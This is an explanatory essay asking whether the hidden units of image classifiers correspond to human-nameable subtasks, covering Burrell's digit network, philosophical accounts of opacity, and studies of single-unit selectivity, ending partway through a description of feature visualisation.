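# Do the internal features of image classifiers match subtasks that people can understand?

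## What image classifiers are expected to learn, and the handwritten-digit example

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. For example, it might label a scanned pen mark as one of the ten digits, or a photograph as "mud turtle". Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks. A programmer chooses the network's general layout and supplies example pictures with their correct labels, but does not write the steps that lead from the picture to the answer. An automatic procedure instead adjusts thousands or millions of numbers inside the network until its answers mostly agree with the labels.

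Teachers often fill in those steps with a plausible account in which the network first finds short edges, then joins them into strokes or parts, and finally identifies the whole object from its parts. Each step would be a subtask, an intermediate step whose result helps the network classify the image. Each would also match a concept, a category that people use and can name, such as "wheel" or "closed loop". Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, disputed this account in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). She looked inside a small network that recognises handwritten digits and found no such steps.

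### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and in a greyscale image each pixel is a single number for brightness. An image of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size for practice with digits, is therefore a list of 784 numbers. The network processes this list with units, also called artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight of its own, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

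activation = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + bias)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and the activation is the unit's output for a given image. In older networks and those used for teaching, σ is usually the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any sum z to a number between 0 and 1. Newer networks more often use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive sums unchanged.

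3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from a mathematics video channel, shows how to build an edge detector by hand from one such unit. Almost all of the 784 weights are zero. A short row of pixels has positive weights, and the pixels just above and below it have negative weights. The weighted sum is then largest when the row is bright and its surroundings are dark. Without the negative weights, a big bright blob would produce just as high a sum as a thin edge. With a bias of −10, the weighted sum has to pass 10 before the unit becomes properly active. Since there is one weight per pixel, anyone can lay the weights out as a 28 by 28 picture, which in this case would show a thin bright line with dark borders. Burrell's argument relies on weight pictures of this kind.

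Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input. The network in the 3Blue1Brown lesson has 784 input values, two hidden layers of 16 units each and an output layer of 10 units, one per digit. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. The network's answer is the digit whose output unit has the highest activation. Even this small network has 13,002 adjustable numbers: 12,544 weights and 16 biases for the first hidden layer, 256 weights and 16 biases for the second, and 160 weights and 10 biases for the output layer.

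Training sets those numbers. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the opening chapter of Michael Nielsen's online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, explains the process in full. Its examples come from MNIST, a public collection of scanned digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 by different writers for testing. The weights start at random values. For each training image, the procedure compares the ten outputs with the desired ones (1 for the correct digit, 0 for the rest). It squares the differences and averages them to get the loss. Gradient descent then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats. Nielsen explains that the procedure doesn't directly maximise the number of correct answers because most small changes to the weights leave that number the same, which makes it hard to tell which changes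 would help. Both measures are calculated only from the outputs, and neither includes a term for what the hidden units respond to.

In the network so far, every unit of the first hidden layer has a weight for every pixel. In a convolutional network, each unit has weights for only a small patch of the image, perhaps 5 by 5 pixels. The network applies the same 25 weights at every position, so it can detect a pattern learned in one part of the image anywhere else. The output is a grid of numbers called a channel, and the numbers are high where the patch matches the weights. Researchers commonly treat a whole channel as one unit and take the largest or average value in the grid when they want a single activation. Most convolutional networks also shrink these grids between layers, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each small block. This step is called pooling. Nielsen covers convolutional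 networks in a later chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*.

Many recent systems instead use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens and then passes through ordinary units like those above. The network computes the mixing weights afresh for each image. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied six such models, which divide each image into 196 or 256 tokens depending on the patch size. They describe the dominant practice in computer vision as training one large general model and then adapting it to particular tasks. To turn each model into a classifier, they froze its weights and trained a single linear layer on top, with one weighted sum per category. They trained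 this layer on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs under 1,000 labels. In such a classifier, the pretrained part does almost all the computation between the pixels and the label, and its training may not have involved the classifier's categories at all.

### The expected hierarchy

Nielsen introduces the idea of legible hidden units to explain why a digit classifier should have ten output units, when four would be enough to encode ten digits in binary. He supposes that four hidden units each detect a different curved fragment, and that the four fragments together make up a 0. The output unit for "0" then only has to check whether all four hidden units are active. An output unit for the first binary digit of the answer would have no such simple check, because there is no obvious link between the shapes of a numeral and its binary code. Nielsen then heavily qualifies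 the argument, writing that "this is all just a heuristic" and that nothing forces the network to work this way.

Later in the chapter, Nielsen asks whether people will understand networks whose weights nobody chose, and he answers with a thought experiment about faces. A designer might divide "is this a face?" into "is there an eye in the top left?", "is there a nose in the middle?" and so on. The question about the eye can be divided into questions about an eyebrow, eyelashes and an iris, and the division continues until the questions are simple enough for single units connected to the pixels to answer. Nielsen admits that nobody could set the weights of such a network by hand and that it would have to learn them. Yet a few lines later, he takes for granted that deep networks succeed because they can build up a hierarchy of concepts. This claim is much stronger than the heuristic about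 the 0, and the thought experiment is weak support for it because a person chose the subtasks in the imagined network, whereas nobody chooses them in a trained one.

3Blue1Brown presents the same hierarchy for digits and calls it a hope. People recognise a digit by piecing together loops and lines. A loop consists of short edges, and a long line is a long edge or several short ones. So the first hidden layer might have one unit per little edge, and the second one unit per loop or line. A unit for an upper loop would respond to any roughly loopy pattern near the top of the image, whatever its exact pixels. The output layer would then only need to learn which parts go with which digit. The lesson is not independent of Nielsen's book. In the notes to *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* (2017), 3Blue1Brown recommends the book as a walk through the code behind the channel's example.

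Other teaching texts present this expectation as fact. *Detecting patterns in the hidden layer*, a passage in an O'Reilly guide to the Apache Spark software, states that hidden units "will detect the presence of certain substructures" of a symbol, such as forward slashes, back slashes and horizontal lines. The researchers who developed the training method were more careful. In an early paper on networks for speech recognition, Plaut and Hinton wrote that learning turns the intermediate units into an "ecology" of useful feature detectors that complement one another. Detectors can be useful and complementary even if none of them matches a shape that has a name.

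### Burrell's network and its relatives

Burrell's recogniser had one hidden layer of 25 units. She printed the weights into each unit as a small greyscale picture and looked for subtasks that a person might expect, such as detecting a horizontal bar, a closed oval or a diagonal line. None of the pictures showed one. She then trained the network again from a different random start and got a different set of pictures. Burrell took this to illustrate one of three forms of opacity, which means that a person does not know something that matters about how a system reaches its output.

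Burrell's example resembles a digit-network exercise in Andrew Ng's machine-learning course on Coursera. The exercise's script, headed *Machine Learning Online Class*, also specifies 25 hidden units. In the script, Ng invites students to display the hidden units to see what features they capture, and the accompanying handout reportedly describes them as detectors of strokes and other patterns. Burrell may have been looking at this exercise or a close copy, since the number of hidden units matches, though she describes the input as an 8 by 8 grid and Ng's script sets it at 20 by 20. A University of Oslo exercise has the same layout as Ng's, with 5,000 images of 20 by 20 pixels and 25 hidden units.

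The discrepancy matters a little because an 8 by 8 grid leaves hardly any room for a recognisable oval, since a pen stroke is a pixel or two wide and a weight picture has only 64 squares. With 400 squares there is room, so the absence of ovals is more informative. It matters more that two people seem to have looked at the same kind of picture, and one saw stroke detectors where the other saw no strokes. Neither applied a numerical test, and a vague light smear with a dark edge can pass for a stroke if the viewer expects strokes.

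Choosing which pictures to examine can also bias the conclusion. In the University of Toronto's *CSC321 Project 2*, a digit assignment for undergraduates, students train a network with 300 hidden units, pick two interesting weight pictures and explain what the units accomplish. With 300 pictures to choose from, it is easy to find two that look meaningful. The assignment also provides the weights leading out of a hidden unit, which Burrell's pictures lack. For the sample unit, they include 0.66 for one digit and −0.76 for another. If the outputs run in order from 0 to 9, an active unit counts as evidence for a 9 and against a 2. These weights show the unit's function fairly precisely, even if its picture resembles no named shape.

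3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* examines the network after training, when it classified about 96 per cent of new images correctly. The weights into the first hidden layer looked "almost random", with some loose, blobby patterns instead of the expected little edges. When given an image of random noise, the network confidently classified it as a 5. A network that required particular strokes before giving a digit a high score should have given all ten digits low scores, but the test is suggestive at best because noise may also activate a real edge detector. 3Blue1Brown attributes the confidence mainly to the training, in which every image was a clear, centred digit and the cost function never rewarded uncertainty. The images of the weights can only help test whether the first hidden layer detects edges. They can't show whether the second detects loops, because each of its units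 has just 16 incoming weights, one from each unit in the first, and these don't form an image.

The result of Burrell's second training run also needs careful interpretation, because some difference between runs is inevitable. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so shuffling the 25 units along with their weights doesn't change the network's answers. A fair comparison therefore requires pairing up the units from the two runs before checking whether their pictures agree. If the pictures still differ, then training can produce more than one set of intermediate steps, and a network can succeed without using bars and ovals as one of them.

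Digit recognition is also easy enough that many different methods work. Nielsen guessed the digit from the image's average darkness alone and got 22 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. A support vector machine, an older learning method with no hidden layer to train, classified 94 per cent correctly on its default settings and can exceed 98.5 per cent with tuning. So an accuracy above 90 per cent is poor evidence that a network has learned to detect strokes.

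Burrell's network and 3Blue1Brown's are also limited because neither is convolutional. Their training makes no use of which pixels are next to each other. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image by the same fixed rule, people couldn't read the digits, but a network of this type would learn them just as well. It also can't apply a pattern learned in one region of the image to another. It treats a horizontal bar near the top and the same bar lower down as unrelated inputs, and 16 or 25 units are too few for a separate bar detector at each height. These conditions are very unfavourable to clean stroke detectors.

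Hidden units connected to every pixel can still learn local patterns. A slide from a University of Toronto lecture, *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units*, shows a hidden layer in which every unit has a weight for every pixel, yet most units respond to local features. Adding together a subset of those features reproduces any handwritten 2 very accurately. The network's task was to reconstruct images of a single digit. Small reusable fragments are useful for that, but may not be for telling ten digits apart. So full connection to the pixels cannot fully explain Burrell's blobs.

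The small networks show that a network can classify digits well without a first layer of units that look like edges or strokes. This finding may not apply to larger or convolutional networks, and there is stronger evidence for units that people can interpret in large convolutional networks.

### Why accuracy does not favour legible units

A classifier can give good answers without having units that people can understand, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a classifier has to compute a score for a digit from two shapes, a bar and a loop. Let a = 1 if the bar is present and 0 if it is absent, define b the same way for the loop, and let the correct score be 2a + b. The obvious network has one unit for the bar, with outgoing weight 2, and one unit for the loop, with outgoing weight 1.

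Another network has the units p = a + b and q = a + 2b, and computes the score as 3p − q. Substituting gives 3a + 3b − a − 2b, which is 2a + b again. All four possible images confirm it:

| Image | a | b | 2a + b | p | q | 3p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shape | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bar only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Loop only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bar and loop | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

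The two networks give the same score for every image, so they have the same accuracy and the same loss, and training based only on the outputs does not favor either one. But p and q each respond to both shapes, and neither has a natural name. Any two mixtures of a and b would work as well, as long as neither is a multiple of the other, because the outgoing weights can undo the mixing. There are infinitely many such pairs, and only a few are easy to interpret. If the bar and loop units each took a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the weight picture of p would show a bar with a loop laid over it. With 25 units and a few dozen shapes, one would expect the weight pictures to look roughly like grey blobs.

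The shapes can still be recovered from the second network, because q − p gives b and 2p − q gives a. A weighted combination of the units in a layer, such as 2p − q, is called a direction. Here people can understand two directions but neither individual unit, so someone who inspected the units one at a time would miss both shapes.

The example is simpler than real networks because its units only add. ReLU would change nothing in the table, because p and q are never negative, but a sigmoid would bend the values and the cancellation would no longer be exact. Training can also include pressures other than accuracy. Many programmers add a penalty for large weights to the cost, and here the penalty would be smaller for the legible pair, whose outgoing weights are 2 and 1 rather than 3 and −1. That is partly luck, because the units (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, with outgoing weights 3/√2 and 1/√2,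 also produce 2a + b, and the squares of all the weights add up to 7 in both networks. A penalty on squared weights therefore cannot separate these two networks, but a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights favours the legible pair. The University of Toronto's lecture on face recognition, *how nets see*, shows hidden units from networks with each kind of penalty, and describes hidden units in general as summaries of the data that are useful for computing the outputs. The basic cost rewards only that kind of usefulness, and p and q are as useful as a and b.

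### Detection, use and composition

When people say that a network "finds strokes", they may be making any of several claims about its features, some stronger than others. A feature is a property of the input that a unit or a direction responds to.

Detection is the weakest. It holds when a feature is active while a concept is present, as when a unit has a high activation for images that contain a loop. Testing for it requires images without the concept as well as images with it. In the table, p is at least 1 whenever the bar is present, so a test that included only images with bars would wrongly identify p as a bar detector. The image with a loop alone shows that it isn't one, since p is 1 there too.

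The claim that the classifier uses a feature is stronger, because it means that the classifier's answer depends on the feature. A network might contain a perfect loop detector whose outgoing weights are all zero, in which case the detector would not affect the answer. Establishing use requires changing the feature's activation and checking whether the answer changes. The choice of what to change also matters. Raising p by 1 while holding q fixed raises the score by 3, but this is equivalent to adding two bars and removing a loop, a change that no image could produce. Raising both p and q by 1 is equivalent to adding a single bar, and it raises the score by 2, the correct amount for a bar.

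Composition, the strongest of the claims, requires that legible features be built from simpler legible features by a rule that people can state. For example, the loop feature might become active when the edges around a ring are active together. Nielsen's imagined face network and the digit network that 3Blue1Brown hoped for are both examples of composition. A network could lack composition even if it had a loop feature and its answer depended on that feature, because the loop feature might be computed from a combination of blobs that nobody could describe.

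Burrell concludes that the network does not break the task into subtasks people would recognise, so she denies composition and probably use as well. Her evidence is narrower than that conclusion. It consists of 25 pictures, one for each hidden unit, and none shows a bar or an oval. This is strong evidence against the idea that each hidden unit stands for one stroke, but much weaker evidence against a stroke that exists only as a direction spread over many of the units, because such a stroke need not show up in any single picture.

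## The forms of opacity

Burrell looked for strokes to make a point about opacity. Critics were already complaining that nobody could see how automated decision systems worked, and she argued that this complaint mixed several kinds of ignorance, each with a different remedy. Philosophers of science have since drawn further distinctions, mostly with scientific computing in mind. Many of these forms of opacity have little to do with subtasks. For example, a company could keep a network secret even if the network found strokes just as 3Blue1Brown had hoped.

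### Opaque to whom, and when

Much of the later debate starts from a definition by the philosopher Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know, at that time, all of its epistemically relevant elements ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). The same network can therefore be opaque to its user but not to its programmer, and it can stop being opaque to the user as they learn more about it.

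Under this definition, a process is opaque if even one relevant element is unknown, so its opacity depends largely on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys lets that vary with the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, he notes, one reader may treat a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to state. People can disagree in the same way about digit classifiers. A postal manager who wants to know how many letters will go astray needs an error rate measured on ordinary envelopes and can reasonably ignore the hidden units, but someone who asks whether the network detects loops has to examine them.

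Humphreys also defined a stronger condition. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He allowed that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to an equation that computers now solve by brute calculation. Strictly speaking, the solution would replace the opaque process, and nobody would need to understand the old one.

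Burrell's network is an awkward case for the stronger condition. Classifying one image on the 8 by 8 grid she describes takes 64 × 25 = 1,600 multiplications in the first step and 25 × 10 = 250 in the second. At ten seconds each, a person could do these in a little over five hours, not counting the additions. So if the network is still opaque to someone who has done all the arithmetic, the reason must be something other than the speed or quantity of the calculations.

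### Burrell's three forms and their remedies

The most familiar of Burrell's forms of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. A firm may hide its classifier to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it, as spammers would if they knew a filter's rules. Burrell proposes opening the code to scrutiny, by regulation if necessary. If publication would do harm, an independent auditor could examine the system in confidence.

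Technical illiteracy is the form of opacity that affects people who have the code but can't read it. Reading and writing programs is a specialist skill, so Burrell recommends wider education in computational thinking.

Her third form, which affects experts as well, comes from a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and the way people reason and assign meanings. Training her digit network adjusts about 1,900 numbers together, whereas people tend to reason in short chains about a few named things. The remedies she discusses for this form are more modest, and none of them makes the original network easier to understand. They are keeping machine learning out of some critical decisions, simplifying a model by dropping inputs that hardly affect its answers, and checking the outcomes for discrimination without reading the inner workings.

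DataEthics, a website about the ethical use of data, highlighted Burrell's conclusion that investigating opacity takes several methods at once. The digit network shows why one method would not be enough. Publishing its weights would end the secrecy, but most readers would see only a list of numbers. A programming course would let them do the five hours of arithmetic, but they would still find, as Burrell did, that none of the 25 pictures matched a stroke.

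Burrell also held that a model simple enough to follow is unlikely to be of much use. This explains her own example less well, because the digit network is tiny by modern standards and she still could not read it. The mismatch must therefore involve more than size.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel examines the opacity that remains for skilled people. She sets aside secrecy and illiteracy and divides this opacity by what a person would have to know to remove it. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

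Creel argues that each form of opacity can occur without the others. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many languages and arrangements, so someone can know the algorithm without knowing the code. In her main example, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented one model in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed, though everyone knew what the packages were supposed to compute. Someone may also understand both the algorithm and the code and still be wrong about a particular run. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the program would not reveal the change.

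The remaining case, in which a person can follow the code without knowing the algorithm, matters most for image classifiers. Humphreys had suggested that breaking a process into acceptable steps would make it transparent. Creel replies that anyone can break a program into steps, since a computer always follows some path through it. Given the weights and an image, a person could work out every unit's response, layer by layer, and predict the label. The trace would still not explain why the network classified the image successfully, how much each unit contributed to the result, or why another network behaves differently. Tracing more images doesn't help much, because the examples don't provide a general rule and there are too many possible images to trace them all. Even an 8 by 8 grid of black or white pixels allows about 18 billion billion images.

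A trace can be complete without making the overall rule clear. In the earlier example of the bar and the loop, the table lists every calculation for every possible image, yet a reader could check all four rows without noticing that a bar always adds 2 to the score and a loop always adds 1. Noticing this rule gives functional transparency. The reader doesn't need a name for either hidden unit, since the mixed units p and q lead to the same rule.

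Creel's categories do not fit neural networks exactly. Her structural transparency requires an understanding of how the code produces its result, and a list of unit activations hardly provides that. She allows that the trace shows how the code carries out the algorithm "in this sense", at least for smaller networks, but warns that a map of so many tiny parts would not be enough. She also points out that machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one the network has learned. Programmers know the training algorithm in full because they wrote it.

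There may not always be a learned algorithm shorter than the weights. Creel quotes a phrase that Humphreys took from the vision scientist David Marr, about problems solved by many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a digit network were like that, an accurate account of it would amount to a list of its weights, and there would be no subtasks to find. The textbook hierarchy of edges, strokes and digits assumes that a shorter description exists, as does every method of looking for one.

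### How a network learns and what it has learned

Boge, a philosopher of science who takes many of his examples from particle physics, divides the opacity of deep networks differently. He uses "h-opacity" for opacity about how a network changes in response to data, and "w-opacity" for opacity about what it has learned, in particular which properties of the data account for its success. He treats them as two dimensions of one problem because the same training process produces both.

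Boge proposes a test to show that neither reduces to the other. Two aspects of a process's opacity are independent if researchers can address each with its own set of variables, the two sets don't overlap, and they refer to different features of the process. He cites a pair of studies that meet this condition.

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied how networks learn by measuring how much information each hidden layer carried about the input and about the desired output throughout training. Information about the output rose in an early phase, and information about the input fell in a later one. The inputs were patterns of dots on a sphere that could have stood for almost anything, so every variable in the study described the network. Saxe and colleagues later reported that the finding depends heavily on the network's activation function. This doesn't undermine Boge's argument, which requires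 only that a study of this type be possible.

By contrast, *What is the Machine Learning?*, a 2018 paper by Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek, examined a network that separated collisions involving a hypothetical new particle from ordinary background collisions. They reweighted the data so that a chosen quantity, such as the particle's reconstructed mass, no longer helped to distinguish the two kinds of collision, and measured how far the network's performance dropped. They called this "data planing". In one version of the hypothetical physics, removing the mass information reduced performance to chance. In another, performance fell to chance only when they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly out. The analysis did not use any details of the network's training.

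Planing would work for digits too. Nielsen's guesses from average darkness beat chance, so darkness carries information about the label. A researcher could reweight the images until every digit had the same distribution of darkness and see whether a network's accuracy fell. But someone has to think of darkness first. The physicists could plane away the mass because they already had the concept of mass and a formula for it.

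Boge is more generous about another of his examples, a 2014 study in which Baldi and colleagues compared deep networks with shallower methods on simulated collisions. They supplied either low-level measurements alone, such as one component of a particle's momentum, or those measurements plus high-level quantities that physicists calculate from them, such as mass. The shallower methods did much better with the high-level quantities. The deep network gained only a little from them, and Baldi and colleagues concluded that it was discovering for itself the insight they contain. That is a reasonable guess, but the comparison measured only performance. A network may use everything that mass reveals about a collision without having any unit or direction whose activation tracks mass, just as a digit network may use the difference between a 0 and a 1 without having a loop detector. Planing has the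 same limitation, since it identifies the information that success depends on but not how the network represents it.

Humphreys discussed internal representation in 2009, before deep networks had become common in image recognition. He observed that traditional science used representations tailored to human abilities, whereas the representations used in computational science also have to suit the machine. In a footnote, he wondered how far people could understand conceptual categories that are not human. He has since written about representational opacity, which concerns whether people can interpret the representations a system uses. Of all these terms, it is the closest to Burrell's worry about the digit network, whose steps are few enough to follow but do not seem to match any concepts that people share.

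### Size, training and chance

Søgaard proposed a similar division in 2023 and asked what causes each kind of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its training data led to its weights. These two kinds of opacity are distinct. Suppose one network reaches certain weights through training, and another happens to get the same weights from its random starting values. The second has no training history, yet both networks must be equally easy or hard to understand as classifiers.

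To identify the causes of opacity, Søgaard takes a model that everyone regards as transparent, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions), adds one suspect property and considers whether this makes it opaque. He concludes that non-linearity is harmless on its own, because a person can follow a couple of functions that bend at a threshold. Continuous values are also harmless. Parts with no assigned meaning are harmless too, since scientists often work with compound or unobserved variables. Size causes inference-opacity, because nobody can keep thousands of conditions in mind. Training-opacity comes from learning in small batches whose order affects the result, and it can occur in a network with only two adjustable numbers. Søgaard suggests that no small model is inference-opaque, but he admits he cannot prove that size is the only cause.

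Søgaard disagrees with the idea that an alien vocabulary makes networks opaque. The units p and q support his view, since with only two of them anyone can translate back to bars and loops. Burrell's network is also consistent with it, since 1,900 numbers are far too many to hold in mind. But if size is the cause, her network's opacity is not evidence that its subtasks are strange. A flowchart with a million questions would be inference-opaque even if every question was as plain as "is there a loop at the top?". Knowing whether a network is opaque therefore doesn't tell us whether its subtasks are legible.

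*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026), the most recent analysis, focuses on training. It uses "learning opacity" to mean a lack of understanding of how a network's weights change over time and of the phenomena that appear along the way, such as benign overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely and still does well on new ones. This is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns only how the data produced the weights. Stein and Raidl contrast learning opacity with prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that the finished network encodes.

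Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, meaning a system whose state changes by a fixed rule. The weights are the state, the training procedure is the rule and the training data are the surroundings. They find that training has three properties that make complex systems in nature hard to understand. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones. Training involves feedback, because each adjustment depends on the current weights and also changes them. The outcome is also sensitive to the examples used. They suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible, since a procedure without these properties would no longer learn in the same way.

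Full access does not remove this kind of ignorance. A programmer who records the random starting weights and the order of the images can usually repeat the training exactly, but may still not know why it produced one set of blobs rather than another. The analysis does help explain why Burrell's second training run produced new pictures, since the result is sensitive to the starting weights. It does not show whether either set of weights contained a stroke detector. To find that out, an investigator needs the finished network and some images.

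### One digit classifier, several kinds of ignorance

Suppose a company sells a network like Burrell's for reading postcodes. The table applies the main distinctions to it.

| Form | What is unknown | To whom | What would remove the ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy (Burrell) | The weights and the training images | Everyone outside the company | Publication, or an auditor with access |
| Technical illiteracy (Burrell) | What the code and the weights mean | People who cannot program | Education |
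| Mismatch (Burrell) | What the hidden units do, in terms a person can reason with | Everyone, including the programmers | A legible account of the same network, if there is one |
| Functional opacity (Creel) | The rule that leads from pixels to a digit | Everyone, including the programmers | A statement of the rule that correctly predicts answers to new images |
| Structural opacity (Creel) | How the software carries out the calculation | Anyone who has not studied the code | A map of the code, or comparison with another version |
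| Run opacity (Creel) | What happened to one envelope on one machine | Anyone without the records | The scan, the logs and the state of the hardware |
| w-opacity (Boge) | Which properties of the images separate the digits | Everyone, until someone tests for them | Data with one property removed at a time |
| Inference-opacity (Søgaard) | Why, in general, an image gets its label | Experts who inspect the network | An accurate summary short enough to keep in mind |
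| Learning opacity (Stein and Raidl) | Why training produced these weights | Everyone, including the programmers | A better theory of training |

Whether the network's features match human subtasks is mainly a question about functional opacity, specifically about the learned algorithm. Burrell's mismatch and Humphreys's representational opacity are claims about why the answer may be hard to get or express. Boge's w-opacity only partly overlaps with this question. If accuracy collapses when researchers remove all information about loops, the network was relying on that information, but this does not establish that it had a loop feature, let alone one built from edges. Secrecy and run opacity can prevent or spoil an investigation, but removing them would leave the same question to answer.

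### Whether opacity prevents understanding

Scientists also use networks to learn about the world, and philosophers disagree about whether opacity hinders this. Sullivan argues that it mostly does not. She compares networks with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which black and white counters on a chessboard move when too few of their neighbours share their colour. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours produces segregated blocks. People can learn from the model how segregation could arise without knowing which programming language was used, or whether a computer was used at all. Sullivan thinks understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a shortage of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. A classifier for skin lesions does fairly well by this standard, because medicine already has independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer.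 There is no comparable evidence for a classifier meant to infer sexual orientation from a face.

The Schelling comparison supports less than this. Only the code of his model is hidden, and everyone knows the rule that moves the counters. In Creel's terms the model is functionally transparent, which a trained network is not. Boge accepts Sullivan's point for h-opacity, since one can learn from a network's results without understanding its training in detail, but he holds that w-opacity does obstruct understanding. Reducing link uncertainty seems to require some knowledge of what the network learned. If a skin classifier were responding to the rulers that doctors sometimes place beside a suspicious mole, the medical evidence about moles would not bear on what the classifier detects.

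Creel also wants transparency because it helps people catch errors. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep about 100 of the 600 million collisions they detect each second, and some of them said that letting a deep network choose which to keep would be "a nightmare". They would not be able to reconstruct why the network had discarded a collision, and they would no longer have the data to check.

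Duede defends opaque networks using an old distinction between discovery and justification. The source of a hypothesis need not matter if scientists can test it by other means. In one of his cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others, looked at which inputs mattered most, and then proved a theorem about the connection. The proof is sound regardless of how the network worked. This defence is convincing wherever an independent check exists, but it offers little to the collider physicists.

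It also assumes that people can put the network's suggestion into words. In Boge's most troubling scenario they can't, because an exploratory search without labels turns up a new phenomenon that can only be understood with concepts nobody yet has. The mathematicians didn't have this difficulty because every input to their network was a named, defined quantity. The inputs to an image classifier are pixels, and learning which ones mattered most only identifies a patch of the picture. Someone still has to work out which properties of the patch the network responded to.

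## What single units respond to

Weight pictures like Burrell's only work for units connected directly to the pixels. Researchers study deeper units by finding the images that activate a unit most, or by comparing its activations with labels for concepts such as "dog" or "striped". *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that capture correlations from methods that change something and observe the outcome. Both ways of studying deeper units only capture correlations, so they can provide evidence that a unit detects a concept, but not that the classifier uses that information.

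### The images with the highest activations

The simplest procedure is to run a network on many thousands of images and look at the ones that activate a unit most. For a channel, researchers usually also crop each of these images to the patch around the channel's highest activation. If the top nine patches all show dogs' faces, they label the unit "dog face".

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied this procedure to a large classifier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), and also traced each high activation back to the pixels. They set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations roughly in reverse, which gave a picture of the pattern that had excited the unit. The pictures showed corners and coloured edges for the second layer, textures such as mesh for the third, and dogs' faces and whole objects for the highest layers. This looks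 a lot like the hierarchy Nielsen imagined. The nine photographs for one unit in the top layer seemed to have little in common, but the traced pictures showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

The images that activate a unit most strongly can be misleading, however. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) examined units in AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012, using 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. For one unit, 59 of the top 60 images showed Monarch butterflies. An earlier study of scene classifiers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75 per cent of its top 60 images showed the same thing, and this unit meets that criterion. But the collection contained 1,241 Monarchs, so the top 60 included only about one in twenty of them. Another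 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

A lower threshold would include more Monarchs but also more other images. Gale and colleagues measured this trade-off with a score called informedness, which is the share of Monarchs above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. The best unit scored 0.91, so at most 9 per cent of the other images were above its threshold. With 720,000 other images, that could be about 65,000, so up to 98 per cent of the images above the threshold could show something other than a Monarch. Gale and colleagues give a higher figure of over 99 per cent.

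Comparing averages makes units look even more selective. One common index is (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the mean activation for a class and μ₂ is the mean for all other images. If μ₁ is 10 and μ₂ is 0.5, the index is 0.90. Since ReLU turns many activations into zeros, μ₂ is often tiny and the index is close to 1. In one AlexNet layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90 per cent of the 60 images that activated them most in a single class.

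Gale and colleagues concluded that convolutional classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is a matter of terminology. Their standard is hard to meet because any test for something rare produces many false alarms. A unit that is active for most butterflies and a tenth of all other images is a poor butterfly detector, but it could still be useful to a later layer that combines it with hundreds of other units.

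### Synthesising an image

A photograph of a butterfly also contains leaves, shadows and a blurred background, and any of these might be what activates the unit. Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, avoids photographs by computing an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible:

x* = the image x that maximises s(x) − λR(x)

Here s(x) is the unit's activation for image x. R(x) is the regulariser, a penalty for images of an unwanted kind, and λ sets its strength. A common regulariser adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalises speckled images. The usual way to find x* is gradient ascent:

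1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and calculate s(x) − λR(x).
3. Work backwards through the network to find how much a small increase in each pixel would raise or lower this value. These numbers, one per pixel, are the gradient.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
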